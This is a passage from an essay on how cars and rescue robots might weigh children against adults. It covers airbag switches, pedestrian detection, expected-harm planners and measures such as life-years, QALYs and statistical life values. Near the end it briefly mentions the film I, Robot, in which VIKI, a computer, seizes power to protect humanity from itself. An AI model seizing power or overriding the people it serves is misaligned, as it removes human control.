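An airbag switch allowed a car to treat a child and an adult differently in the same seat, which warnings and weaker airbags did not, but only if somebody remembered to use it. From January 1998, owners who had someone at special risk in the vehicle could apply to have a switch installed, at an estimated cost of $38 to $63 for one seat.

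NHTSA's *Air Bag On-Off Switches* (1997) estimated that switches could prevent 177 child deaths between 1998 and 2001 if people used them for every child in the front seat. But 9 more passengers would die for each 1% of teenage and adult passengers who always kept the airbag off, so the benefit would disappear if about 20% of them did so. The margin was much smaller for driver's airbag switches. They could save 45 drivers if everyone at risk used them, but another 42 would die for each 1% of other drivers who kept the airbag off.

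Many people wanted airbag switches they didn't need. In a January 1997 survey, 67% of respondents were interested in one for the passenger airbag. By August the figure was 26%, and it dropped to 16% after interviewers explained the benefits, precautions and price. NHTSA therefore required owners to certify that they or another user of the vehicle belonged to a risk group. It acknowledged that the switches might still cause more deaths than they prevented, but went ahead, again partly to keep the public's trust in airbags.

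A sensor in the seat could automatically distinguish a child from an adult. In 2000, the Department of Transportation announced a rule that let carmakers use technologies such as weight sensors and two-stage inflators to control or prevent airbag deployment. An airbag could stay off for a child, stay off whenever someone was too close, or inflate gently. The rule took effect in stages from September 2003. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had confirmed no cases of an airbag killing a child in a low- or moderate-speed crash of a car certified to the new requirements.

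Weakening every airbag protected children but gave up some protection for adults, because everyone got the same bag. With a sensor, a car could deploy a forceful bag for a large man and none for a child. Registering that a passenger was a child removed much of this conflict, so the engineers no longer had to decide how many adults' lives to risk for each child's.

A weight sensor does not measure age, so it may mistake a small adult for a child and switch off an airbag that would have saved her. It may also mistake a child with a heavy bag on her lap for an adult and let the airbag fire at her. Moving the weight threshold to make one mistake less common makes the other more common.

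People also disagreed about how powerful airbags should be to protect unbelted adults. The 2000 rule set the barrier test for unbelted dummies at 25 mph. Public Citizen's *White House Caves in to Auto Industry on Air Bag Standard* argued for 30 mph because airbags save the most lives in faster crashes. The Department of Transportation said that, given the uncertainty, it had chosen the approach that best assured improved protection for people of all sizes without compromising efforts to protect children and short women.

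### Detecting children in the road

Pedestrians are harder to detect than passengers, who sit in a known place, because they can appear anywhere, at any distance, and partly hidden behind something else. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on more than 8,000 street images. The detection rate was about 20 percentage points higher for adults than for children.

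These were research detectors working on single camera images. A self-driving car usually takes many images a second, and may combine them with lidar and radar. But a child who is hard to detect in one image, perhaps because she is small and half hidden, will probably be hard to detect in the next. So a detector that misses a child in 40% of images would probably miss her in five images in a row more often than the roughly 1% of the time expected if the misses were independent. In a case like the Santa Monica collision, where the car had less than a second, even a short run of misses would use up much of the time for braking.

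Detecting a child doesn't guarantee that a car will avoid her. *Cruise Knew Its Self-Driving Cars Had Problems Recognizing Children* (The Intercept, 2023) describes internal safety documents from Cruise, a now-closed robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The documents included a warning that its cars might not take extra care around children. In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still struck it with a side mirror at 28 mph. Cruise told The Intercept that it gave children the highest safety priority.

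If Waymo's car in Santa Monica did detect the girl immediately, the first step worked there too. Immediate detection doesn't show whether the software labeled her as a child or had predicted that a child might come out from the line of cars.

Tests with dummies check the whole system, from detection to braking. In *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), the American Automobile Association drove four ordinary cars with automatic braking at 20 mph toward a child dummy that darted out from between two parked cars. The cars hit it 89% of the time. NHTSA's 2024 braking rule includes a similar test, in which a child-sized dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight. The car must avoid it at speeds up to about 31 mph.

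A car can pass such a test without having a category for children, since it only has to stop. This is an advantage if the aim is to prevent collisions, because a car gets no credit for classifying the dummy correctly if it fails to brake. But the dummy's size and path are fixed, and carmakers know both in advance, so a good result is weaker evidence that the car would stop for a toddler who sits down in the road or a child who turns back halfway across. The early airbag test had a similar limitation, since an airbag that protected a man-sized dummy could still kill a child.

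### Predicting harm and ranking lives

A seat sensor uses the label "child" only to predict harm. It switches off the airbag because the bag would probably injure a child, and this would be a good reason however much the sensor's designers valued the child's life.

Predicting and ranking enter a planner's calculation at different points. For each person near a possible path, it could calculate:

expected harm = chance of hitting the person × chance that the person dies if hit × weight

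The predicted path affects the first term, and the estimated injury affects the second. Someone who thinks a child's life should count for more would change the third term, the weight. If the weight is 1 for everybody, the planner does not rank lives by age, even if it uses age to estimate the other two terms.

Age affects the second term mostly because older people are generally the most fragile. NHTSA noted in its airbag rule that older drivers are at greater risk than younger ones in a wide range of crashes because they are frailer. In *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011), Tefft estimated that a 70-year-old pedestrian hit at 25 mph runs about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. Davis compared children, adults under 60, and people aged 60 and over in *Relating Severity of Pedestrian Injury to Impact Speed in Vehicle-Pedestrian Crashes* (2001).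 At the same impact speed, the oldest group was much more likely to die, while the difference between children and younger adults was smaller.

A child's height can matter as well as her age. A low car usually strikes an adult's legs first, but a tall pickup may strike a small child in the chest or head. A planner might therefore estimate injury better if it used height and the shape of the car's front end as well as age.

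Accurate predictions can lead to a choice many people would find disturbing. Suppose a car must hit either a 10-year-old or a 75-year-old at the same speed, and the child has a 10% chance of dying and the older person a 30% chance. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic that the older person's risk is higher. A planner that gives both lives the same weight will steer toward the child, because she is more likely to survive. It would avoid her only if it gave her life more than three times the weight of the other person's.

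So a planner that predicts injuries without ranking people can still treat them differently by age. The planner in this example does not rank lives by worth, but it still hits the child because of her age. Someone could object that this punishes her for her resilience. The example also matters for laws that forbid a vehicle to rank people by age, because those laws may or may not cover estimates of injury. Leaving age out of the estimate would avoid the problem, but the planner would then estimate the same harm for both people even though the older person is in three times as much danger.

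The two uses also differ in what happens when the label is wrong. If a car can't tell whether a small figure by the road is a child, it can treat the figure as a child and slow down, which may delay its passengers by a few seconds. A forced choice has no such safe default. If the system spares a short adult because it has misclassified her as a child, it hits somebody else instead.

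## What a life is counted in

In the last example, a planner would have spared a 10-year-old rather than a 75-year-old only if the child's life had more than three times the weight. Whether it should have that weight depends partly on whether the designers count lives or remaining years. The two people count equally if the unit is lives, but the child counts for much more if it is years. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) reports that, at 2024 death rates, an average American has 69.5 years left at age 10 and 12.5 at age 75.

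Most of the available units come from medicine and safety regulation. Officials use them to share out donor organs, decide which drugs to fund, or judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Those decisions usually take months and concern people the officials will never meet. An engineer who uses one of these units in a car or a rescue robot also adopts the assumptions behind it.

### Lives, years and healthy years

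Counting each life as one is practical because the system needs only the number of people it can save, so errors in estimating their ages can't affect its decision. If it can save either one child or one adult, with equal chances of success, this method gives no reason to prefer either, so a designer might break the tie with a lottery.

The approach also has a moral rationale. The philosopher John Harris argued in *The Value of Life* (1985) that people who want to go on living all stand to lose the same thing, the rest of their lives, however long that may be. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, quote his view that "each person's desire to stay alive" deserves the same respect. They agree that people have equal moral status, but they think a pure lottery ignores too much, because it seems wrong to them to choose at random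 between someone who would gain 40 years and someone who would gain four months.

A life-year is one year of remaining life that a rescue preserves. The case for counting life-years is that if living another year is good, living more of them is better. Counting life-years can favor a smaller group over a larger one. Persad and colleagues think it is unclear whether lives or life-years should take priority in a choice between one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years and three 70-year-olds who would each live another 10. Saving the three preserves more lives but only half as many life-years.

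Life tables give averages, which differ between groups. Arias and colleagues put the remaining life expectancy of 10-year-old American girls at 72.0 years and that of boys at 67.1. For Asian children the figure is 76.2, and for American Indian and Alaska Native children it is 62.1. A system that used the most detailed table would count an Asian child's life as worth 23% more than an American Indian child's. Few people would accept that, especially as part of the gap presumably comes from poverty and worse health care. A designer can avoid it by using one table for everybody, but that means deliberately ignoring information about remaining life expectancy, which the system is meant to measure.

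Economists often discount future years, giving them less weight the further away they are. At 2% a year, a year of life 50 years from now counts for 37% of a year now. Discounting reduces a child's advantage over an adult, because most of her extra years lie far in the future. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson note in *Are Some Lives More Valuable?* (2003) that many economists and philosophers, including Frank Ramsey, have objected to discounting well-being. It is hard to see why a child's 60th year should matter less than an adult's because she will reach it later.

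A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is a life-year multiplied by a score for health, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is as bad as death. Britain's National Health Service has used a score of 0.85 for moderately impaired mobility, so ten years with that impairment count as 8.5 QALYs. QALYs are meant for comparing treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. For most children the adjustment makes little difference, since they have many healthy years ahead.

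A rescue robot that counted in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) would rank a disabled child below a healthy child of the same age with the same chance of survival. Persad and colleagues point out that someone who has adapted to a wheelchair might value another year as much as anyone else does. They also object that the method gives equal weight to QALYs instead of treating people equally.

### The price of a small risk

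Regulators use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with costs. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $900 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $9 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value is $9 million. This value measures how people trade money against small risks to themselves, so nobody has to put a price on certain death. Most estimates come from the extra pay that workers receive in dangerous jobs.

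How much people will pay to reduce a risk of death depends partly on their wealth, so a system that used each person's own figure would rank the rich above the poor. Agencies avoid this by applying an average to everyone.

Children have no wages to study and little money to spend, so researchers have to look at what adults would pay to protect them. *Valuing Children's Fatality Risk Reductions* (Robinson, Raich and Hammitt, 2019) relies on four surveys that valued children and adults by the same method. The value for a child was between 1.2 and 3.0 times the value for an adult, with a midpoint of 2.1. The lowest ratio was not statistically different from 1.

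Two studies of what people actually bought found no premium for children. The child-to-adult ratio was 0.7 for bicycle helmets and 1.0 for car safety features. Robinson and colleagues considered both studies weak, with some reason. The helmet result depends on the assumption that every helmet lasts four years. If children's helmets last two years and adults' last eight, the ratio rises above 1.

Some governments and international bodies have adopted a multiple anyway. Robinson and colleagues report that Norway's finance ministry suggested doubling the adult value for children, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development suggested multiplying it by 1.5 to 2. US agencies have generally used one value for all ages, except for the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates goods such as toys and window blinds.

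Guidance from CPSC (2024) set the value at $13.0 million for an adult and $26.0 million for a child. CPSC argued that a single value understated the benefits of rules that protect children. It had considered counting life-years instead. At a 2% discount rate, an infant has about 39.7 discounted life-years left and a 48-year-old has 24.2, a ratio of 1.6. But that method values a year equally at every age, and it would have required forecasts of deaths for each year of childhood, sometimes from only a handful of records.

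The policy lasted less than two years. On February 24, 2026, CPSC's *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* restored a single value for all ages. The agency thought that a few surveys, none of them about product injuries, were too little evidence for doubling the value of a child's life. It objected that a person's value would halve on her 18th birthday, and it worried that courts would strike down rules based on the method. It also warned that similar reasoning could lower the value of older people's lives, which had caused an outcry when the Environmental Protection Agency tried it in 2003. The 2024 guidance had applied the doubling to the main estimates, though the notice describes it as part of a sensitivity analysis, a check on how results change under different assumptions.

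The choice of value can decide whether a rule passes. Critics writing for the Cato Institute accused the agency of changing its ground rules to make a standard for window-blind cords look worthwhile. The cords were killing about nine people a year. Preventing all nine deaths would be worth $117 million a year at $13.0 million each, or $234 million at the child's value.

Economists also disagree about whether the premium fits their other evidence. CPSC cited a study of American workers in which the value of a statistical life peaked at age 39. *A Tale of the Tails* argues that a premium for children would be inconsistent with such a pattern. Nobody has wage data for children, though, so extending the pattern to age 10 is a guess.

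A mother who would pay twice as much to protect her daughter as to protect herself is probably expressing love for her daughter. Her love is a good reason to make cribs safer, but a poor guide to how a stranger's car should choose between her daughter and somebody else.

### Weights that depend on the life already lived

Life-years measure only the time a person has left. Under the fair-innings argument, named after a batsman's turn in cricket, the years a person has already lived also matter. Williams (1997) describes it in *Intergenerational Equity* as the feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of perhaps 70 years, that someone who dies earlier has missed out, and that someone who lives longer is "living on borrowed time".

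There are two ways to turn this into weights. Harris defended the equal claims of everyone who wants to live, but he also described a threshold version, in which everyone below a certain age has the same claim and everyone above it has a weaker one. Under this version, a 1-year-old and a 35-year-old count equally. Williams preferred a graded version, in which a person's claim grows with the gap between the age at which they would be expected to die without help and the normal span. If the normal span is 70 years, a child who would die at 10 is 60 years short, and an adult who would die at 35 is 35 years short.

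A fair-innings rule differs most clearly from counting life-years when a child is already ill. If a 10-year-old has a disease that will kill her at 12, rescuing her from a river preserves two life-years, far fewer than rescuing a healthy adult. Under a fair-innings rule, her illness doesn't weaken her claim, because she has had only 10 years. Williams later argued in *Inequalities in Health and Intergenerational Equity* (1999) that an innings should be judged by how healthy a person's years have been as well as by how many there were.

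A rule that strictly favors whoever has lived least would put newborn babies first. Persad and colleagues reject this. They think it is worse for a woman to die at 20 than for a baby to die at two months. Their complete-lives system gives the best chance of treatment to people between about 15 and 40, and lower chances to the youngest and the oldest.

The curve combines two opposing principles. One gives the youngest the highest priority, which then falls steadily with age. The other is based on investment. Parents and teachers have put years of care into an adolescent, who has also begun to form long-term plans, and an early death wastes all of this. Priority under this principle rises through childhood and levels off in young adulthood. If investment has more weight, the combined priority rises and then falls.

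Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) argue in *Standing By Our Principles* that a poor adolescent ranks equally with a rich one, because they count the investment people are entitled to have received by a given age, not the amount spent on their education. They also reject a suggestion from their critics Samuel Kerstein and Greg Bognar that infants rank lower because they are not yet persons. In their view, a doctor who treats an adolescent before an infant has made a tragic choice between two persons.

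Age is also only one part of the system, which includes prognosis and the number of people saved. In one of the critics' cases, a doctor can save either an infant who would live to 80 or a 20-year-old who would live only five more years. Persad and colleagues would save the infant, because only she can have a complete life. But they describe the system as a framework and "not an algorithm", and they give no numbers for balancing its principles, so an engineer would have to supply those numbers.

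Jeff McMahan ranks infants lower for a different reason. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he argues that how bad death is for someone depends on how much good life she loses and on how closely memory, plans and character tie her present self to that future. He calls the result her time-relative interest in continuing to live. A baby loses more years than anyone else, but she has no plans for them and will remember nothing of her present life when she is grown.

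McMahan supports this with an imaginary cure. A 20-year-old has a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her a long, happy life, but it would erase her memory and change her personality completely. Many people would hesitate to take it, which would make little sense if only the amount of future life mattered.

The account can be written as a multiplication:

interest in living = value of the future lost × strength of psychological ties to it

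McMahan doesn't put numbers on the ties. If remaining years stand in for the value of the future and an adult's ties count as 1, a 1-year-old's 78.4 years outweigh a 35-year-old's 45.6 unless the child's ties are weaker than 0.58. The same reasoning would lower the weight of someone with advanced dementia. This reasoning also applies less directly to a car than it first seems, because McMahan thinks killing one person is as wrong as killing another, even when one loses much more by dying.

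### Four people under each unit

The table compares people aged 1, 10, 35 and 75, with the 35-year-old's weight set at 1. It assumes that each person will die at once without help and live for the average remaining time with it. The remaining years come from the life table for the whole US population in 2024, and the discounted row uses a rate of 2% a year. The QALY row uses Swedish figures from Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, which imply an average health score over the rest of life of 0.85 at age 10, 0.83 at 30 and 0.79 at 70. Each person gets the score for the nearest of those ages. The table sets a fair innings at 70 years. The ties in the last row, 0.4 at age 1, 0.9 at age 10 and 1 for the adults, are invented numbers.

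| Unit or account | Age 1 | Age 10 | Age 35 | Age 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One life as one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Life-years | 1.72 | 1.52 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Life-years, discounted | 1.34 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.37 |
| QALYs | 1.77 | 1.57 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Money value, current CPSC practice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Money value, CPSC's 2024 guidance | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair innings, threshold | 1 | 1 | 1 | Below 1 |
| Fair innings, years short of 70 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1 | 0 |
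| Complete lives | Below 1 | Below 1 | 1 | Below 1 |
| Time-relative interests | 0.69 | 1.37 | 1 | 0.27 |

The 1-year-old's rank changes most. She comes first or ties for first in most of the rows, but she falls below the 35-year-old under complete lives and, with these numbers, under time-relative interests. The 10-year-old ranks at least level with the 35-year-old except under complete lives, because she is still a few years younger than the ages it favors. So a designer who wants to "put children first" has to specify which ages. A rule that treats everyone under 18 alike matches the 2024 guidance but hardly any of the philosophical accounts.

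The rows also differ in how many 75-year-olds it takes to equal one 10-year-old: one if each life counts as one, two under the 2024 guidance, about three and a half in discounted life-years, and about six in QALYs. If the weight is the number of years short of 70, no number of 75-year-olds is enough. In the planner example, the child needed more than three times the older person's weight, so she would have been saved if the planner had counted life-years but not if it had used the doubled money value.

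The child's advantage is much smaller against adults in their thirties. No row gives a 10-year-old more than twice the weight of a 35-year-old, so none would favor saving one such child over two such adults, although the 2024 guidance would give a tie. People who feel that a child should come before several adults need a larger multiple, such as the 3.0 at the top of the survey range, or a reason that isn't based on weights.

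### What the public and health systems choose

Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson tested such weights on road safety. They mailed a survey to 2,500 Swedes and used the answers of 1,382. Each person made seven choices between pairs of road projects that would save different numbers of people. The survey gave the age group of those saved and said whether they were drivers or pedestrians. The answers imply that respondents valued saving one 10-year-old pedestrian as much as saving about 1.6 pedestrians aged 30, or 3.3 aged 70.

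A Swedish 10-year-old had about five times as many years left as a 70-year-old, so respondents favored the child less than a count of life-years would imply. They implicitly valued each remaining year of the 70-year-old's life about one and a half times as highly as each of the child's. Discounting future years at roughly 2% to 4% a year can account for this. But respondents also valued drivers less than pedestrians of the same age, by 17% at age 30, 12% at 50 and 31% at 70. They may have thought drivers were more responsible for the danger or better protected from it, and none of the units in the table reflects either factor.

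Survey results can depend more on how researchers ask the question than on what people think. An earlier study that asked each person a single question found that respondents valued saving one 30-year-old as much as saving 41 people aged 70. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson suspect that people asked only one question use it to express a general attitude that the young should come first, without paying much attention to the numbers.

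In *Are Health Gains to Children and Adolescents More Important Than Health Gains to Adults?*, Peasgood, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2026) used the person trade-off method with 2,098 Australians. Respondents chose between treating 100 children of a certain age and 100 adults aged 40 or 55, with the same benefit for each patient. The researchers then shrank the group a respondent preferred until the respondent considered the two options equally good. If someone thought that treating 80 children was as good as treating 100 adults, a child's benefit had a weight of 1.25 relative to an adult's.

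Average weights for ages 4 to 24 were mostly between 1 and 1.3. When the benefit was an extra two or five years of life, one-month-olds and two-year-olds had weights below 1, much as the complete-lives system would predict. But when the benefit was preventing pain, even the youngest were weighted more heavily than adults, generally above 1.2.

Using these weights in a rescue robot would require care, because they apply to equal gains and so are weights for a year of life, not a whole one. A 10-year-old whom a robot pulls from a river gains decades more than a 40-year-old does, and the survey left that difference out. Some respondents also didn't want to give a baby two more years because her parents would spend them waiting for her to die, which may explain the low weights for infants. That reason doesn't apply if the rescue gives her a normal life.

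Respondents also disagreed sharply, which the averages don't show. Among those who could decline to choose, 45% favored the younger group for a two-year extension of life, 28% favored the older one and 27% favored neither. Some would rather treat one patient of their preferred age than 100 of the other. When Peasgood and colleagues asked directly about care that extends life, 55% said priority should be the same at every age, and 33% would put children first. More than 46% of the trade-off answers conflicted with the same person's answers to the direct questions.

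Health systems may favor children without stating how much extra weight they give them. In *Social value of a childhood QALY*, Li, Mortimer and colleagues (2026) analyzed recommendations made from 2005 to 2023 by the committee that advises Australia's government on which drugs to subsidize. The committee was more likely to recommend treatments for children than treatments for adults, even after the researchers accounted for cost-effectiveness, the quality of the evidence, the severity and rarity of the disease, and the lack of alternatives. These were real funding decisions, but they differ from the choice facing a robot with room for one passenger, because approving a child's drug doesn't mean turning away a particular adult.

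### Whether weighting by age is discrimination

Some of the Australian respondents called the questions "ageist" or even "illegal". A rule that gives less weight to 75-year-olds may look similar to one that gives less weight to women or to members of one race, which would plainly be unjust.

The usual reply is that everyone passes through every age, whereas nobody passes through every race and few people live as both sexes. Persad and colleagues argue that a rule favoring 25-year-olds has also favored a person who is 65 now, because she was once 25. They would still call it ageist to put older people last because of a stereotype, such as the belief that older people contribute nothing. But they think it is fair to consider that older people have already had more years. The philosopher Norman Daniels adds that a prudent person who had to spread a fixed amount of lifesaving care over her own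 life would put more of it into her early years, to improve her chance of growing old.

This reply works only if people live under the same rule all their lives. A woman who is 75 in 2026 was 10 in 1961, when no car could have given her priority as a child. If engineers introduce such a rule now, it will put her at a disadvantage without ever having protected her. That unfairness would fade over several decades, but people alive today would bear it.

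The reply also doesn't answer Harris's point about equal loss. Even if the 75-year-old has no complaint about how the rule has treated her over her whole life, she will lose everything she has left if the machine goes to someone else. Someone who thinks a person's claim to rescue rests on this loss can accept that age rules are unlike racism and still refuse to use them.

For infants, the reply fails in a different way. Every 75-year-old has already been 25, but some babies will die before they reach that age. At 2024 death rates, 99.75% of American 1-year-olds reach 15, so nearly all of them would eventually benefit from a rule that favors adolescents, but a baby whom a robot leaves in the water under that rule will die without benefiting from it.

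## Expected value: chance multiplied by weight

Weights alone can't settle a rescue, because a machine also has to consider how likely each person is to survive. The expected-value rule combines the two by choosing the act with the highest total:

value of an act = sum over people of (chance of survival given the act × weight)

A planner that minimizes expected harm follows the same rule. Each person's chances of living and dying add up to 1, so the act with the highest weighted sum of survival chances also has the lowest weighted sum of death chances.

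Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gave a simple version of this calculation for self-driving cars, using a severity score for each possible outcome instead of a weight for each person. He thought the hardest technical part was estimating the probabilities and the hardest moral part was scoring the severities. His outcomes range from property damage to death, so the same scale has to cover both a dented door and a child's death.

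### The river in numbers

The robot in *I, Robot* calculated that Spooner had a 45% chance of survival and Sarah had an 11% chance. Suppose that neither could survive without help. If both lives have a weight of 1, going to Spooner has an expected value of 0.45 and going to Sarah 0.11. Over 100 such accidents, a robot would save about 45 people if it always went to the man and about 11 if it always went to the girl.

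The robot would choose Sarah only if her life had more than 45/11, or about 4.1, times the weight of Spooner's. At exactly 45/11, the break-even weight, the two rescues have equal expected value.

The robot would still choose Spooner if it counted life-years. Grau describes Spooner as approaching early middle age, so 35 is a reasonable guess. According to Arias and colleagues, an American man of 35 has an average of 43.5 years left and a girl of 12 has 70.0. Going to Spooner therefore saves an expected 0.45 × 43.5 = 19.6 life-years, and going to Sarah saves 0.11 × 70.0 = 7.7. Using one table for both sexes changes the figures only slightly, to 20.5 and 7.4. The robot would choose Sarah only if Spooner were at least 67.

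The other weights in the previous section are also too small. Doubling the value of a child's life raises Sarah's total to 0.22, and tripling it, as in the highest survey ratio, raises it to 0.33. A designer who counted life-years and also gave each of a child's years a weight of 1.3, near the top of the Australian averages, would give Sarah a weight of about 2.1, roughly half of what she needs.

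The result could change if Spooner had some chance of getting out alone, since a rescue should count only for how much it raises a person's chance of survival. Assuming Sarah had no chance without help, a robot that gave both lives the same weight should have gone to her if Spooner's chance of getting out alone was above 34%. If the robot counted life-years, the threshold would be about 27%.

### Probabilities formed in a second

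The break-even weight also depends heavily on Sarah's 11% chance. If her true chance were 25%, the break-even weight would fall to 1.8. The table keeps Spooner's chance at 45% and shows whom the robot would save if it gave Sarah 1.6, 2 or 3 times his weight. The 1.6 is the ratio of their life-years.

| Sarah's chance | Break-even weight | Weight of 1.6 | Weight of 2 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
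| 5% | 9.0 | Spooner | Spooner | Spooner |
| 11% | 4.1 | Spooner | Spooner | Spooner |
| 20% | 2.3 | Spooner | Spooner | Sarah |
| 25% | 1.8 | Spooner | Sarah | Sarah |
| 30% | 1.5 | Sarah | Sarah | Sarah |

So the choice between these three weights matters only if Sarah's chance is between 15% and about 28%. Outside that range, the robot does the same thing under all three. An error in the robot's estimate could easily matter more than the choice of weight.

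Such an error could come from several small ones. To estimate Sarah's chance, the robot might multiply the chances that it can reach her in time, that she will still be alive, that it can get her out of the car and that she will then recover. Suppose it puts these at 60%, 70%, 65% and 40%, each assuming that the earlier steps succeed, which gives 11%. If each should have been a quarter higher (75% instead of 60%, for example), the true figure is 27%.

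Engineers can check estimates like these against results. About 11% of the rescues to which a robot gives an 11% chance should succeed. But checking this takes many rescues. Three successes in 20 attempts would be unsurprising whether the true rate was 11% or 25%, and few robots will attempt even 20 rescues from sunken cars. Simulations can supply more cases, though they rely on assumptions about how people drown.

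The rule can still be used when the chances are uncertain. If the robot thinks Sarah's chance is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, it should use the average, 11%, for a single choice. Estimates that are too high or too low will sometimes send it to the wrong person, mostly when the two totals are close. Close totals could also make a robot that recalculates many times a second turn back and forth as its estimates change slightly, much like Winfield's dithering robot. Engineers could prevent this by having the robot change course only for a clearly higher total.

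Goodall would have a car calculate its confidence in each estimate, based partly on the quality of its sensor data. In his full version of the bridge case, the car can leave the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past works if the bus swings back into its own lane and otherwise causes a severe crash. Suppose a severe crash scores 10 and the head-on crash, which is moderate, scores 5. If the bus has a 10% chance of swinging back, squeezing past has an expected severity of 9, so the car should take the head-on crash. Squeezing past is better only if that chance is above 50%. A car that badly misjudged the bus's movement would choose the crash that is probably worse.

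### Biased estimates for small bodies

Errors that mostly go in one direction are more serious, because they act like a hidden weight. If a system underestimates a child's chance of survival, the effect on her total is the same as giving her life less weight:

effective weight = chosen weight × (estimated chance / true chance)

If a robot estimates a chance of 11% when the true chance is 25%, a weight of 1 works like a weight of 0.44. Even if its designers doubled the weight of a child's life, the effective weight would be 0.88, so the robot would still undervalue her. But anyone who inspected its weights would think the robot favored children.

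There is reason to expect this kind of bias, because the research detectors that Li, Chen and colleagues tested found children less often than adults. Suppose a planner multiplies the harm of a collision by its confidence that a figure is a person, which is 0.6 for a half-hidden child and 0.9 for an adult in plain view. The child then counts for two-thirds as much as the adult, although both have a weight of 1. Engineers could avoid this by treating any figure as certainly a person once the planner's confidence passes a low threshold. Raising the weight of children instead would overcorrect whenever the child was in plain view.

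A model of children's survival that seems safely pessimistic in a car could also be dangerous in a rescue robot. If engineers think children die more easily than they really do, the car will overestimate the harm a collision would do and take extra care to avoid a child. The robot will underestimate what a rescue can achieve and stop trying to save her too soon.

### Equal weights and unequal bodies

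Even when the estimates are accurate and every life has the same weight, age can affect the decision. The earlier planner hit a 10-year-old because a 75-year-old was three times as likely to die. Those chances were invented, but Goodall quotes a similar ratio that the traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans reported for drivers. If a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old collide in identical vehicles, the older driver is three times as likely to die. A woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a drunk driver twice as likely as a sober one.

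The pattern among pedestrians is less clear. *Walking against traffic and pedestrian injuries in the United Kingdom* covers 44,488 pedestrian casualties, of whom 3.2% died. The share who died was highest among elderly people, at 4.5%. That gap is much smaller than the one Evans found, but it doesn't show the effect of frailty alone, because people of different ages may walk on different roads and meet traffic at different speeds.

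Children aren't always more likely than adults to survive being hit. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* found that pedestrians under 10 struck by buses and trucks had 1.78 times the fatality risk of people in their twenties struck by cars. Because the vehicles differ as well as the ages, this doesn't show that children are frailer than adults in the same collision. But it suggests that a planner's survival figure for children should depend on what hits them.

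With equal weights, the rule protects the person whose chance of survival the machine can raise most. In a crash, this usually favors the frail, as it favored the 75-year-old. In a rescue, frailty often has the opposite effect, because a frail person may die even if the robot reaches him. The same rule could lead a car to hit a child instead of her grandfather, and a robot to pull her from the water before him. Some designers choose not to let age affect the decision in this way. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), for example, leaves age and sex out of its estimate of harm.

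### The motorcyclist in the helmet

Minimizing harm can also penalize people for being careful. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The helmeted rider is less likely to suffer a serious brain injury, so a car that minimizes harm hits that rider. For the same reason, if it had to hit one of two other cars, it would hit the one with the better safety rating.

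Goodall objects that riders without helmets would consistently benefit at the expense of riders with them. A rule based only on total harm can't account for this because it ignores who bears the harm. The objection applies to families too. If a car had to hit one of two other cars and could detect who was inside each, it might hit the one whose driver had strapped a child into a proper seat. If it could detect that one driver was drunk, a choice based on Evans's figures would be to hit the sober driver.

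The rule also seems unlikely to make many riders stop wearing helmets. Suppose that a rider who is hit has a 20% chance of dying with a helmet and a 32% chance without one. Wearing a helmet would still be safer unless it made the rider more than 60% more likely to be hit, and forced choices are far too rare to raise the risk that much. News coverage of the rule might still put some riders off helmets, but the main objection to the rule is that it is unfair.

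Ignoring the helmet would avoid the unfairness, but more riders would die. With these numbers, a car that chose between the riders at random would kill the one it hit 26% of the time, compared with 20% if it always hit the helmeted rider, which means six more deaths for every 100 such choices. Anyone who would accept those deaths believes that something besides the number of deaths matters, at least when the increase is this small.

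Goodall proposes starting with rules that most people accept, such as preferring injury to death and protecting vulnerable road users first. Where those rules don't settle the matter, the car would use a separate safety measure, which might draw on the value-of-life estimates used in medicine. But both motorcyclists are vulnerable, and hitting either could cause a serious injury, so the measure's designers would still have to decide whether to count the helmet.

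The comparison with children only partly holds, because hitting a child for being sturdier than a 75-year-old doesn't penalize caution. She didn't choose to be sturdier the way a rider chooses to wear a helmet. But if cars repeatedly spared frail people by hitting sturdier ones, Goodall's complaint that one group keeps bearing the harm would also apply to children.

### Whether the robot should have calculated

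Grau considers two explanations for Spooner's anger. One is that the robot miscalculated by leaving things out. Sarah had more years ahead of her, she was probably more capable of joy than the cynical Spooner, and more people may have grieved for her. Grau compares the case to poker, where a player with a poor hand can be right to bet if the pot is large enough. He thinks this explanation is "a bit of a stretch", though not ridiculous.

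The arithmetic supports his doubt. Life-years already give Sarah 1.6 times Spooner's weight, so counting joy and grief would have to multiply that by about 2.5 to reach 4.1. No robot could estimate joy and grief in a second. A rule that counted mourners would also rank an orphan below a child with a large family, which few people who share Spooner's anger would want.

Grau prefers the explanation that the robot was wrong to calculate at all. He points to a later scene in which a robot called Sonny is about to help Spooner defeat VIKI, a computer that is seizing power to protect humanity from itself. Spooner, who has become attached to Susan Calvin, orders Sonny to save her instead. Grau thinks the film suggests in both scenes that a human would save the girl without reflection and would be right to do so.

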